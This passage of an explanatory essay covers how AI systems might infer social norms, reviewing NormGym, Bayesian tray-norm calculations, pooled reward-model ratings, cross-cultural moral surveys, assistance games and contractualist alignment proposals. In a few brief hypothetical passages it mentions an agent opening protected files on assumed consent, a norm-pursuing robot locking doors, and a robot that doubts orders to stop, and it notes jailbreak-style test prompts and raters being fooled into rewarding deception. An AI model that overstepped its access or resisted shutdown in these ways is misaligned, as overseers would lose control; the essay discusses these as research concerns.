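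*NormGym* also provides some evidence on model-free learning. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a standard model-free program separately on each norm for a million steps. The two versions succeeded 8 and 13 per cent of the time in the familiar layout, and only 2 per cent of the time in a new one. When they removed the penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed every errand, so the errand itself was not what made the task hard. This supports the view that model-free learning needs a great deal of experience to acquire norms, but the study did not compare it with a Bayesian rule learner.

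Training did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke a norm. On norms it had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still hardly learned from other agents' behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan suggests another approach in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, in which a language model would propose norms that might explain people's behaviour and a Bayesian calculation would weight each norm by how well it explained that behaviour. The robot that learned household tasks from demonstrations divided the work in a similar way. This approach could use compliant behaviour as evidence of norms, which language models seem to neglect. But while a program can check exactly whether an action breaks a norm in the apple world, a language model would have to judge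 this for norms stated in ordinary language, and every mistake would distort the evidence for or against the norm.

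## Evidence on how far people agree about what is right

In most of the simulated societies, the experienced agents all followed the same norms, so a newcomer had one set of rules to learn. Real groups may be divided. Half the diners in a cafeteria may think everyone should clear their own tray, while the other half think the staff are paid to do it. A visitor who asks which tray norm these diners share is wrongly assuming that they agree.

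### What people can agree on

Diners can act alike, judge the same things to be right, share the same reasons, or accept the same procedure for settling disputes. One kind of agreement does not guarantee another. They may all return their trays when only some think they have to, or all think they have to when only half do it. People who disagree about trays may still accept a vote among the regulars as the way to decide.

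Two diners can also condemn leaving a tray for different reasons, one because a cleaner has to carry it and the other because dirty plates are disgusting. If the cafeteria installed a machine that cleared every table at closing time, no cleaner would have to carry the tray, but dirty plates would sit there all day, so only the second diner would still object. An observer who had recorded their verdicts but not their reasons could not have predicted this disagreement.

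*AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, an essay on how AI systems should treat contested questions, argues that reasons deserve more attention than positions. One person may believe in free will because he feels that he is the source of his actions. Another may believe in it because she thinks freedom only requires acting on one's own reasons without compulsion. The essay rates the second argument as better, although both reach the same conclusion. It also gives the example of a client who asks a therapist whether to leave her partner and is told only that she could leave or stay, when she needed reasons for and against each option.

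When people share a judgment and know that they share it, their agreement is intersubjective. It is more than one person's opinion, but it still depends on what people think, unlike the boiling point of water. A hundred diners who privately hold the same view do not yet have intersubjective agreement, because each may believe that nobody else agrees.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made such expectations part of her definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a norm exists in a group if enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The conditions are that they expect enough others to follow it, and that they believe enough others think they should follow it and may punish them if they don't.

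A norm of this kind can exist even if nobody privately supports it. Suppose each of a hundred diners finds the tray rule pointless but believes that the other 99 would resent an abandoned tray, so they all return their trays. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey of the diners' own opinions would find no support for the rule, but the norm would show up if the survey also covered what they expect from one another. One candid conversation might end the norm, but someone who had only watched the diners return their trays could not foresee this.

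Zhi-Xuan makes the stronger claim that no single person's preferences, even after careful reflection, can settle some questions of value, such as what is beautiful, admirable, racist or just. People settle these questions by evaluating things together, starting from existing standards and arguing over whether to apply or revise them. The essay on working with norms describes a similar process in literature. Feminist critics argued that the canon had excluded women, and universities changed what they taught because of both those arguments and changes in taste.

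If Zhi-Xuan is right, it would be wrong to infer each person's values separately and average them in these matters, because the average leaves out the arguments. But an observer would then have to decide which process of evaluation counts. Universities, churches and courts use different ones, and not everyone has an equal say in any of them.

### A model that expects a single norm

The earlier tray calculation shows what happens when an observer assumes one norm and the group is divided. Each diner returned a tray with probability 0.9 if there was a norm and 0.26 if there was not, and the prior probability of a norm was 0.5. Suppose the visitor now watches 100 different diners. If 70 return their trays, the odds in favour of a norm are:

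(0.9 / 0.26)⁷⁰ × (0.1 / 0.74)³⁰ ≈ 470,000,000,000

If 60 return them, the odds are:

(0.9 / 0.26)⁶⁰ × (0.1 / 0.74)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.004

The visitor is therefore almost certain that there is a norm in one case and almost certain that there is none in the other, although only ten diners in a hundred behaved differently. Each diner who returns a tray instead of leaving it multiplies the odds that there is a norm by about 26, so the visitor's belief changes almost entirely between 61 and 63 returns.

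| Trays returned by 100 diners | Probability of a norm, if everyone or no one is under it | Estimated share of diners under the norm, if the group may be divided |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.004 | 53% |
| 61 | 0.09 | 55% |
| 62 | 0.72 | 56% |
| 63 | 0.98 | 58% |
| 70 | more than 0.999 | 69% |

The visitor saw 70 diners return their trays, which fits neither hypothesis. About 90 should return them if there is a norm, and about 26 if there isn't. The probability of exactly 70 returns is roughly two in a hundred million with a norm, and far lower without one. The visitor becomes certain there is a norm only because the observation fits the other hypothesis even less well.

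In the model behind the right-hand column, the norm applies to a share s of the diners. A diner then returns a tray with probability 0.9s + 0.26(1 − s), and the estimate of s from 70 returns is about 0.69. If every value of s was equally probable beforehand, this model gives 70 returns a probability of about 1.5 per cent, more than 800,000 times the probability if the norm applied to everyone. The estimates for 60 and 70 returns are also similar, as they should be.

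The visitor can learn more by finding out which group each diner belongs to. Suppose 45 of the 50 locals return their trays and 15 of the 50 tourists do. Under the original model, these 60 returns imply that there is no norm. If the visitor runs the same calculation for each group, it is almost certain that the locals have a norm and the tourists don't, and both conclusions fit the numbers well.

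Often nobody knows the groups in advance. If 70 of 100 diners return their trays, the crowd may be divided into two groups, or every diner may return a tray 70 per cent of the time. Repeat visits would distinguish these cases. Suppose the divided crowd has about 75 diners who return their trays nine times in ten, because the norm applies to them or they simply like to, and 25 who do so one time in ten. Someone who returned a tray yesterday will then return one today with probability 0.87, compared with 0.30 for someone who left one yesterday. If all the diners behave alike, both probabilities are 0.70. Even a lasting difference between diners may reflect taste rather than a norm, so the visitor also needs to see who scolds whom.

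### Pooled ratings as votes

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback face a similar problem, because they usually fit one reward model to ratings pooled from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns when the raters differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

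The usual method shows raters two options at a time and assumes that they choose by the Boltzmann rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted model ranks the options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often people choose it over each of the others, on average.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters think a robot should greet people with a bow as its first choice, a handshake as its second and a wave as its third. The other 40 per cent rank the handshake first, then the wave, then the bow.

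| Greeting | Chosen over a bow | Chosen over a handshake | Chosen over a wave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Handshake | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Wave | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the handshake highest, although most raters prefer a bow to either alternative. Without the questions about waving, which is nobody's first choice, the bow would have won by 60 to 40. The handshake may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developers did not choose to compromise and may not know that their method works as a vote.

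Raters who understood this could benefit from lying. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer a wave to a handshake, the handshake's average would fall to 40 per cent and the bow would win. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, have long known that such tactics can work under the Borda count.

Pooling comparisons also hides how strong people's preferences are. In the main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose, with invented utilities, that the information is worth −1 to the richer 80 per cent and 20 to the poorer 20 per cent. Its average value is 3.2, but four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that. If the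 information were worth only 2 to the poorer students, its average value would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. No method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two situations.

When one person chooses many times, their mistakes reveal how much worse the rejected option is, as noted earlier. But in anonymous data, an option that wins 80 per cent of comparisons could be mildly preferred by everyone, or strongly preferred by 80 per cent of people and abhorred by the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average vary in the same way for every option and are independent of one another. Advice about Pell Grants breaks this condition, because opinions about it vary more than opinions about most other advice.

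Their remedy is a model that estimates a spread of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on a public set of chatbot ratings in which half the comparisons asked which reply was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. The data given to the model did not include which question a rater had answered. One version attributed 89 per cent of the variation in value to the replies themselves when trained only on the helpfulness ratings, and 77 per cent when trained only on the harmlessness ratings. Training it on both lowered the figure to 53 per cent, which correctly suggested that something was missing from the data.

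They then tested the models on prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the mixed ratings scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. A model that scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated spread did so for 13 per cent, and was almost as accurate about helpfulness (66 per cent against 68). The ratings in this test were mixed because they answered two different questions, not because they came from two communities. The second model's method also gives a small group of objectors something close to a veto, which is more appealing when they object to bomb-making instructions than when they object to information about grants.

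### Surveys across societies

How much people seem to disagree about what is right depends partly on what researchers ask. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the player decides who dies. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players across the world tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old.

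The strength of these tendencies varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters that the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. The players had chosen to visit the website and were disproportionately young, educated men, so they don't represent their countries. The game also forced a choice each time, so players couldn't say that a car should never consider a pedestrian's age.

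In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse found far more agreement. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of 962 judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

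This is good evidence that people in very different places approve of the same broad kinds of conduct. It is weaker evidence that they share norms, because societies that all praise loyalty to relatives and fairness to strangers may still disagree about whether to give one's brother a job. An ethnographer who writes that "the people admire courage" may also be leaving out the villagers who don't.

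In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 kinds of everyday behaviour, such as singing, flirting, arguing and using a phone, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus or a job interview. Participants rated the combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

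The survey also asked what to do when moral concerns conflict, for example when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to relatives. People in some societies gave more weight to individuals' welfare and freedom, while people in others gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The more individualistic societies had more permissive norms overall, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but they were stricter about behaviour that has bad consequences for others in a particular situation.

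Participants also chose whether someone who disapproved of each behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The pattern of answers was similar in more and less individualistic societies. People therefore seem to recognise much the same objections everywhere but to weigh them differently, and so reach different judgments.

Eriksson and colleagues compared their results for 26 societies with a survey from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. They had predicted that a worldwide trend towards individualism would make norms about vulgarity less strict. An AI system that learned norms from older records would be too strict about some things and too lax about others.

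More than half the participants were students and the average age was 27, so the survey may understate how much societies differ if students around the world resemble one another more than older people do. The survey also defines a society's norm as the average rating from about 54 people for each combination, which can hide disagreement within a society. If the average for kissing on a bus falls in the middle of the scale, everyone in that society may be indifferent, or half may approve and half disapprove.

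### Predicting the average

Language models can predict such averages very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 people in the United States, who judged 37 kinds of behaviour in 15 situations on a scale from 0 to 9. Each participant rated 50 of the 555 combinations. The researchers then asked four language models to estimate the average rating for each combination.

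| Language model | Variation in the averages explained | Average error, in points | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 89% | 0.68 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Participants could give only whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates in the same way made little difference. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

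The comparison in the last column favours the models, because they estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own judgments. If half the participants rate a behaviour 1 and half rate it 8, a model that answers 4.5 has no error, even though nobody thinks the behaviour deserves 4.5, and every participant has an error of 3.5 points.

The published figures show that people's ratings differed. About 40 people rated each combination, and the averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, one person's rating would typically differ from the average by about 1.6 points, roughly twice the models' error.

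Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge whether a behavior is appropriate are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be. If so, a participant whose judgment is far from the average has misread the standard. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for praying aloud in a park, where a dissenter may know what others think and disagree with them. The researchers acknowledge that a better test would also ask people to predict the average.

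The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less acceptable than people did, perhaps because the participants imagined hymn books while the models' ratings reflected reading novels. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a developer who finds that several models agree has less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

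Predicting an average helps a system behave acceptably among strangers, but it doesn't show that the system can work out an unfamiliar norm. The strongest models in *NormGym* managed that only about half the time. A single estimate also leaves out how many people the system will offend. If a third of the people in a country strongly object to something, an assistant needs to know that, and preferably who they are.

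### Consensus as evidence of a universal rule

People draw conclusions from how widely others agree. If nearly everyone condemns bank robbery, people may conclude that it is wrong for everybody, not just by local standards. Philosophers call the view that a claim is true for everyone universalism, and the view that it is true only relative to some standard or culture relativism. Americans tend to be universalists about bank robbery but not about abortion or euthanasia.

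Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that people rate a moral statement as more objective when they think others agree with it. *Rational learners and metaethics* (Ayars and Nichols, 2020) describes several experiments in which participants were more likely to treat a claim as universally true after learning that a vast majority, rather than a bare majority, agreed with it. Participants who rejected universalism still regarded very unusual positions as mistaken.

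Ayars and Nichols argue that it can be reasonable to use consensus to judge whether a moral question has a single true answer. Suppose each person finds the true answer with probability 0.9 if there is one, and every possible split of opinion is equally likely if there is none. Agreement among 18 out of 20 people then favours a single true answer by about 3 to 1, while agreement among only 11 counts against one by nearly 1,800 to 1. Nichols later argued that people start out assuming that a norm holds universally and move away from this assumption when they find little consensus.

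The calculation holds only if people reached their views independently. Suppose the 18 all learned theirs from the same teacher, while the other two made up their own minds. Then there are only three separate opinions, split two to one, and the evidence counts against a single answer by nearly 2 to 1. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, point out that the inference can undermine itself, because if people take consensus as a sign that there is a single truth and adjust their own opinions to fit it, those opinions are no longer independent.

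*The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, simulates a thousand agents who each hold one of two opposite beliefs and are either universalists or relativists about it. From time to time, an agent asks a few others what they believe. A universalist adopts the other belief if at least 70 per cent of the answers favour it, but becomes a relativist if the answers are almost evenly split. A relativist keeps the same belief, but becomes a universalist if nearly all the answers agree.

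When all agents began as universalists, they soon reached full agreement unless their beliefs were almost evenly divided initially, while agents who all began as relativists did so only if one side initially had a clear majority. In further simulations, agents who began as universalists with evenly split beliefs did not converge. But when Sytsma and colleagues made the agents two percentage points less likely to give up universalism and one point more likely to return to it, they all ended up with the same belief.

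Nothing in the simulation made either belief correct, so the agents' final unanimity was evidence only of how they learned from one another. Agents who agreed could coordinate better and earned more in total, but in other simulations universalism entrenched inequalities and eliminated diversity.

Philosophers disagree about what moral consensus would show, even if people reached it independently. In *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, Gustafsson and Peterson (2010) found that if moral facts had even a slight influence on people's opinions, their simulated population would quickly agree, despite false authorities and political upheavals. On this view, lasting disagreement suggests that no such facts influence us. In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) argues that if moral facts were independent of human minds, we should expect a great deal of moral disagreement.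 He thinks there is little, and concludes that there are no such facts. The two arguments rest on opposite predictions from the same hypothesis, so no survey could support either until philosophers settle which prediction is right.

It is also uncertain what people mean when they call a moral claim universal. Bush and Moss argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that no study has given convincing evidence that participants understand questions about this as researchers intend them. Moss et al. (2025) offer evidence that people's answers signal how much disagreement they will tolerate. If so, someone who learns that almost everybody condemns an act may call it universally wrong because intolerance of the act now seems safe, without inferring anything about moral truth.

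People who have never influenced one another may still agree because they have the same needs. Parents everywhere must raise helpless infants, and neighbours everywhere benefit from returning favours. Shared needs could explain most of what Curry and colleagues found in their 60 societies, whether or not the norms are true in any further sense. They would also explain agreement on a rule that benefits everyone who has a say in it but harms those who don't.

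## Arguments over whether inferred norms should guide AI systems

Whether an AI system should act on a norm that it has correctly inferred depends partly on what it would do with the norm.

### Ways to use an inferred norm

Suppose a robot fetches things for diners in a cafeteria. From watching them, it has become 90 per cent sure of a norm that a coat on a chair reserves the table. A woman asks it to find her a table by the window, and the only window table with nobody sitting at it has a coat on a chair.

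The robot's designers could make the norm its objective, so that it tries to ensure nobody in the cafeteria breaks the rule. It would then have a reason to guard other people's coats, or even to lock the doors at lunchtime so that nobody could take a reserved table. If the norm is instead a constraint, it only removes the window table from the robot's own options. The robot then leaves other diners alone, but it would also refuse to move a coat that was blocking a fire exit, unless the designers had included an exception for that case. The designers must also choose how probable a norm has to be before it constrains the robot. Some of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents obeyed only norms to which they assigned a probability of at least 95 per cent, and with that threshold the robot would ignore the coat.

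The designers could instead attach a penalty to violations. Say the window table is worth 5 to the woman, a table at the back is worth 1, and the penalty for breaking the norm is 4. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which leaves the window table worth 1.4, so the robot moves the coat. With a penalty of 10, the window table would be worth −4, and the robot would choose the back. A penalty lets the robot weigh a minor rule against a serious need, but the robot will also override the coat owner's claim for anyone who wants the table badly enough.

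The norm can also help the robot understand the request. Most people who ask for a table mean a free one, so the robot looks at the back. This use of the norm doesn't protect the coat's owner from a woman who says she knows the table is taken and wants it anyway.

Finally, the robot could tell the staff that diners seem to reserve tables with coats, and that people who arrive alone often end up standing. The staff and diners could then decide whether to keep the custom. Someone may notice a mistake before the robot acts on it, but people can't discuss every seating decision.

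An unjust norm would do the most damage if an AI system pursued it as an objective and the least if the system only raised it for discussion, so an argument against one use of inferred norms may not apply to another.

### Helping one person

One long-standing proposal is that an AI system should act on a person's preferences and consider norms only as far as that person cares about them. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) defined a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which the assistant shares the person's reward but has to infer it from what the person does.

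Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that assistance games avoid two faults of training on human ratings. A rater can be fooled into approving of an unhelpful answer, which rewards deception, whereas an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by misleading the user. Rating single replies also discourages a system from asking questions, but an assistant that is unsure of the reward will ask when the answer is useful enough to justify the question.

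Suppose the robot finds a half-eaten lunch and is 70 per cent sure that its owner has finished. Clearing it away is worth 2 to her if she has and −10 if she is coming back. Clearing it without asking is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 on average. If the annoyance of being asked is worth −0.5 to her, asking first is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.9 on average, so the robot asks. Once it is more than 95 per cent sure, it clears the lunch away without asking.

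For years, researchers could solve such games only when there were about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the computer game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person has in mind. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

A standard model-free program failed at this because it had to learn to predict the design and to act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a search program uses those predictions to look ahead. A simulated person working alone completed 71 per cent of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. Together, the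 person and AssistanceZero completed 80 per cent, and the person placed or broke 158 blocks.

The assistant also reduced the number of actions real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls one row too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the row. These results are strong evidence that assistance games can work with a very large set of goals. But there were no neighbours whom the houses could affect, and the players had a fixed design to build.

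Computation still limits the approach. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the two agents learn through repeated interaction. It gives an efficient method whose guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable result. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in ordinary cases. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), solving the full game is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. The paper finds exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, for example when a person exaggerates her first move as a signal and the robot expects her to.

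Every assistant of this kind also needs a model of how people behave, so the theorems about mistaken planners apply to it. If the model is wrong about how people communicate, a well-trained assistant may still serve real users badly.

An assistant can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while they interact with AI systems. If a robot brings a man the same soup every day until he stops wanting anything else, it will then satisfy his preferences every time. A measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish this robot from one that served the tastes he already had. The game that Laidlaw and colleagues define fixes the person's goal at the start, which suits a task like building a house but excludes changes in what the person wants.

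The shared reward covers other people only if the person being helped cares about them. If a woman doesn't mind taking someone else's table, the shared reward gives her assistant no reason to avoid taking it for her.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong alignment target. In their view, people form preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, so a preference is evidence about those things and not the final standard. Aiming at what a person would want if better informed solves part of the problem, since people often change their minds because they learn something. It doesn't help with someone who has taken up a new way of life or adapted to an oppressive one, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

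They propose that each AI system should meet the standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it informs the person and lets them choose. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change without steering them, and refuses to harm others. On this view, the robot should leave the coat alone even if the woman insists, because taking people's tables isn't part of a waiter's job.

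Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already use something like inferred norms to guide AI systems, but don't describe the practice correctly. When a developer asks raters which of two replies is less harmful, the raters apply a standard of harmlessness rather than report which reply they would enjoy.

For systems that affect many people, the traditional answer is to add up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave it a mathematical basis. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the system's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone shares the same beliefs, and that the system prefers any outcome that everybody prefers. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

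U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt its premises, because people can't compare some of their own options, and comparing gains between people is even harder. They think the project is politically unrealistic too, because any company or government able to build an impartial planner for humanity would have strong reasons to build something else.

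Adding up people's answers can also lead to the wrong conclusion if the question measures the wrong thing. In one example, users are asked whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a fair measure of enjoyment, but they are little help in deciding whether the chatbot should generate such stories. One alternative is to give copyright holders a veto.

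Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate its standards. Their position is broadly contractualist, meaning that a standard's authority comes from an agreement that people could justify to one another. On this view, a system can use inference to learn which norms are in force and how people apply them, but a norm that survives only because the people it disadvantages have no say would not gain authority by being inferred.

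The philosopher Iason Gabriel reached a similar view in 2020. He looked for fair procedures by which people with different moral beliefs could agree on principles for AI, without anyone having to prove one morality correct or impose it on the rest. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield puts more weight on existing institutions. Any agreement leaves gaps, which people fill by drawing on customs, courts and one another's reactions. In Hadfield's view, a competent AI system would have to take part in those institutions as they change. A robot that had memorised last year's cafeteria rules, for example, would not know that the regulars had since argued about coats.

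### Estimating what people would agree to

Negotiation is slow, and a robot in the middle of a task can't gather everyone affected. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, with more effort when the case requires it. A system might apply a rule, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way, or simulate a negotiation between the people concerned. Applying a rule takes the least effort because, on this account, rules store the results of earlier agreements.

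One version of the ideal comes from the mathematician John Nash. It ranks arrangements by the product of each person's gain compared with having no agreement. Gains of 9 and 1 give a product of 9, while gains of 4 and 4 give 16, so the second arrangement ranks higher although its total is smaller. The comparison makes sense only among arrangements that leave nobody worse off, since two losses of 4 would also multiply to 16.

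The system scores each method by the expected product of people's gains, minus a penalty for the effort the method takes, and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose a pipe starts to drip on the coat, and the robot has a rule against touching other people's belongings. Moving the coat would be worth 4 to its owner and 3 to a diner who could then mop the seat and sit down, a product of 12. If the penalty for simulating a negotiation is 2, that method scores 10. Following the rule has a penalty of 0.5 and produces no gain, so it scores −0.5. When the pipe is dry and somebody just wants the table, the robot would leave the coat where it is under either method, so the system follows the rule because it takes less effort.

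Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. Breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved in half the cases, and mainly the rule-breaker in the other half. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and did well only on the second half. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first fell in between, using rules for most of the easy cases and negotiation more often for the hard ones.

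The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases they counted whatever a negotiation would produce as correct. The scores therefore show that the models could carry out the method, not that its answers are morally right. The hard cases were also ones where everyone would benefit. An agent at work has to judge for itself whether everyone would benefit, and one that assumes consent too readily will open files it should have left alone. If a correct guess gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 50 points, the agent should go ahead only when it is more than 98 per cent sure that the owner would agree.

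A deeper problem is that the simulated bargain depends on what each side would get without an agreement. Suppose two people can divide 10 units of some benefit. If both would get nothing without a deal, Nash's method gives them 5 each. If one of them would have 6 anyway, it gives that person 8 and the other 2. Similarly, if the cafeteria's regulars can keep tourists out altogether, a simulated bargain may give the tourists only the table by the bins and still count as mutually beneficial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this, and say that a fair agreement may need a fair starting position or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. An observer can't learn either of these by watching how people bargain now.

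### Richer descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system that perfectly serves its operator can still do harm if the operator's aims conflict with other people's interests. In its example, a user wants meaningful connection with friends, but the recommendation system records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. The user could spend the evening scrolling alone without this showing in any of those figures. The paper calls for "full-stack alignment", in which both AI systems and the institutions around them conform to what people value.

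This requires a description of values that keeps its meaning as it passes from one level to the next. A preference ranking doesn't, because it shows that someone puts work before family but not whether the cause is ambition or pressure from a boss. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value or a norm without choosing which ones people should hold. A model might exclude things people want only as a means to something else, and accept a rule as a norm only if a community treats it as binding. It might also require a reason to think that a new value improves on an old one, such as evidence that it corrects an oversight.

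Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with a slogan or a verdict, but when asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, they mentioned things like whether she could talk to people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one such value to another would become wiser, and the method combined their judgments into a graph of which values to prefer in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

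People's acceptance of a procedure matters if the aim is a fair agreement, but it doesn't show that the winning values are the wisest, and people in another country might judge the procedure differently. The interviews also carry a risk that Edelman and colleagues describe in other methods. When someone reaches a view through a long conversation with a language model, it is hard to know how much of it the model suggested.

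For norms, Edelman and colleagues recommend the norm-augmented Markov games in which simulated agents learned to share a river. They hope that agents can recognise norms as collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. The mathematics of the tray rule showed that this works only if the observer can rule out a desire that everyone happens to share. They describe their approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations so far.

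The three contractualist papers share authors, so they corroborate one another less than three independent papers would. Zhi-Xuan and Franklin co-wrote all three, and Levine and Gabriel each co-wrote two.

### What people accept and what is right

Most of the people who rate a chatbot's replies may be unaware of certain kinds of discrimination. A system that learned what counts as harmful from their ratings would then repeat that discrimination, and their ratings would contain no evidence of the mistake. More ratings from similar people would increase the system's confidence in the mistaken standard.

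Oppression can also suppress evidence of the harm it causes. If people who object to a norm are punished, or have come to expect nothing better, few of them will complain. Suppose an observer relies on complaints to detect whether a norm harms someone. If 60 per cent of those harmed would complain in a free society, one person's silence there is fairly good evidence that she isn't harmed. If only 2 per cent would dare to complain under oppression, her silence is almost no evidence. The observer therefore needs to know how free people are to speak before it can interpret their silence, and those who suppress complaints are unlikely to disclose that they do.

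Contractualists reply that AI systems should follow standards that would survive a fair discussion, including objections from those who lose out under current standards, rather than copy whatever people do. Although this answers the charge that contractualists confuse custom with morality, it leaves a practical problem. An observer can infer customs from behaviour, but not the outcome of a discussion that never took place. Someone must decide who would take part, what they would know and when they would have talked for long enough.

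Anyone using inferred norms to guide AI systems must also decide how much agreement is enough. Under majority rule, 60 per cent of a population could approve a norm that exploits the other 40. Requiring unanimity would protect the minority, but it would also let a single slave-owner block abolition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think disagreement is less of a threat than it seems. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can use its own system without a common standard. Where one group's system could seriously harm another, they expect both sides to have an interest in at least a minimum of safety. This is plausible when each group can hurt the other, but it offers less to people who can't hurt the group that threatens them.

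An AI system that learned its norms from old records could delay changes to those norms. If it scolds people for breaking a rule that is falling out of use, the scolding could keep the rule in use and then count as new evidence that it is in force. Levine and colleagues suggest storing each rule together with its purpose. In their example, a town bans noise after ten at night, but every neighbour is at a New Year's Eve party and has agreed to the music. A system that has stored the rule's purpose, protecting the neighbours, could allow an exception. For lasting changes, a cautious design would let AI systems point out conflicts between rules and propose revisions, and leave people to decide whether to adopt them.

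A more radical idea is to treat no source of guidance as final. An inferred norm may be wrong, and so may the person who corrects it or the procedure for interpreting corrections. A system built on this idea would be uncertain at every level. People can't give separate feedback on endlessly many levels, so the system would use what it learns at one level to improve the others. For example, a robot that treats every complaint as evidence that someone broke a norm might find that one regular customer makes most of the complaints, and only about tourists. If the manager tells it to ignore his complaints, it should also learn something general about complaints that single out a group. Such a robot might also doubt an order to stop, so its designers would have to specify which orders it must obey even while unsure whether they are right.

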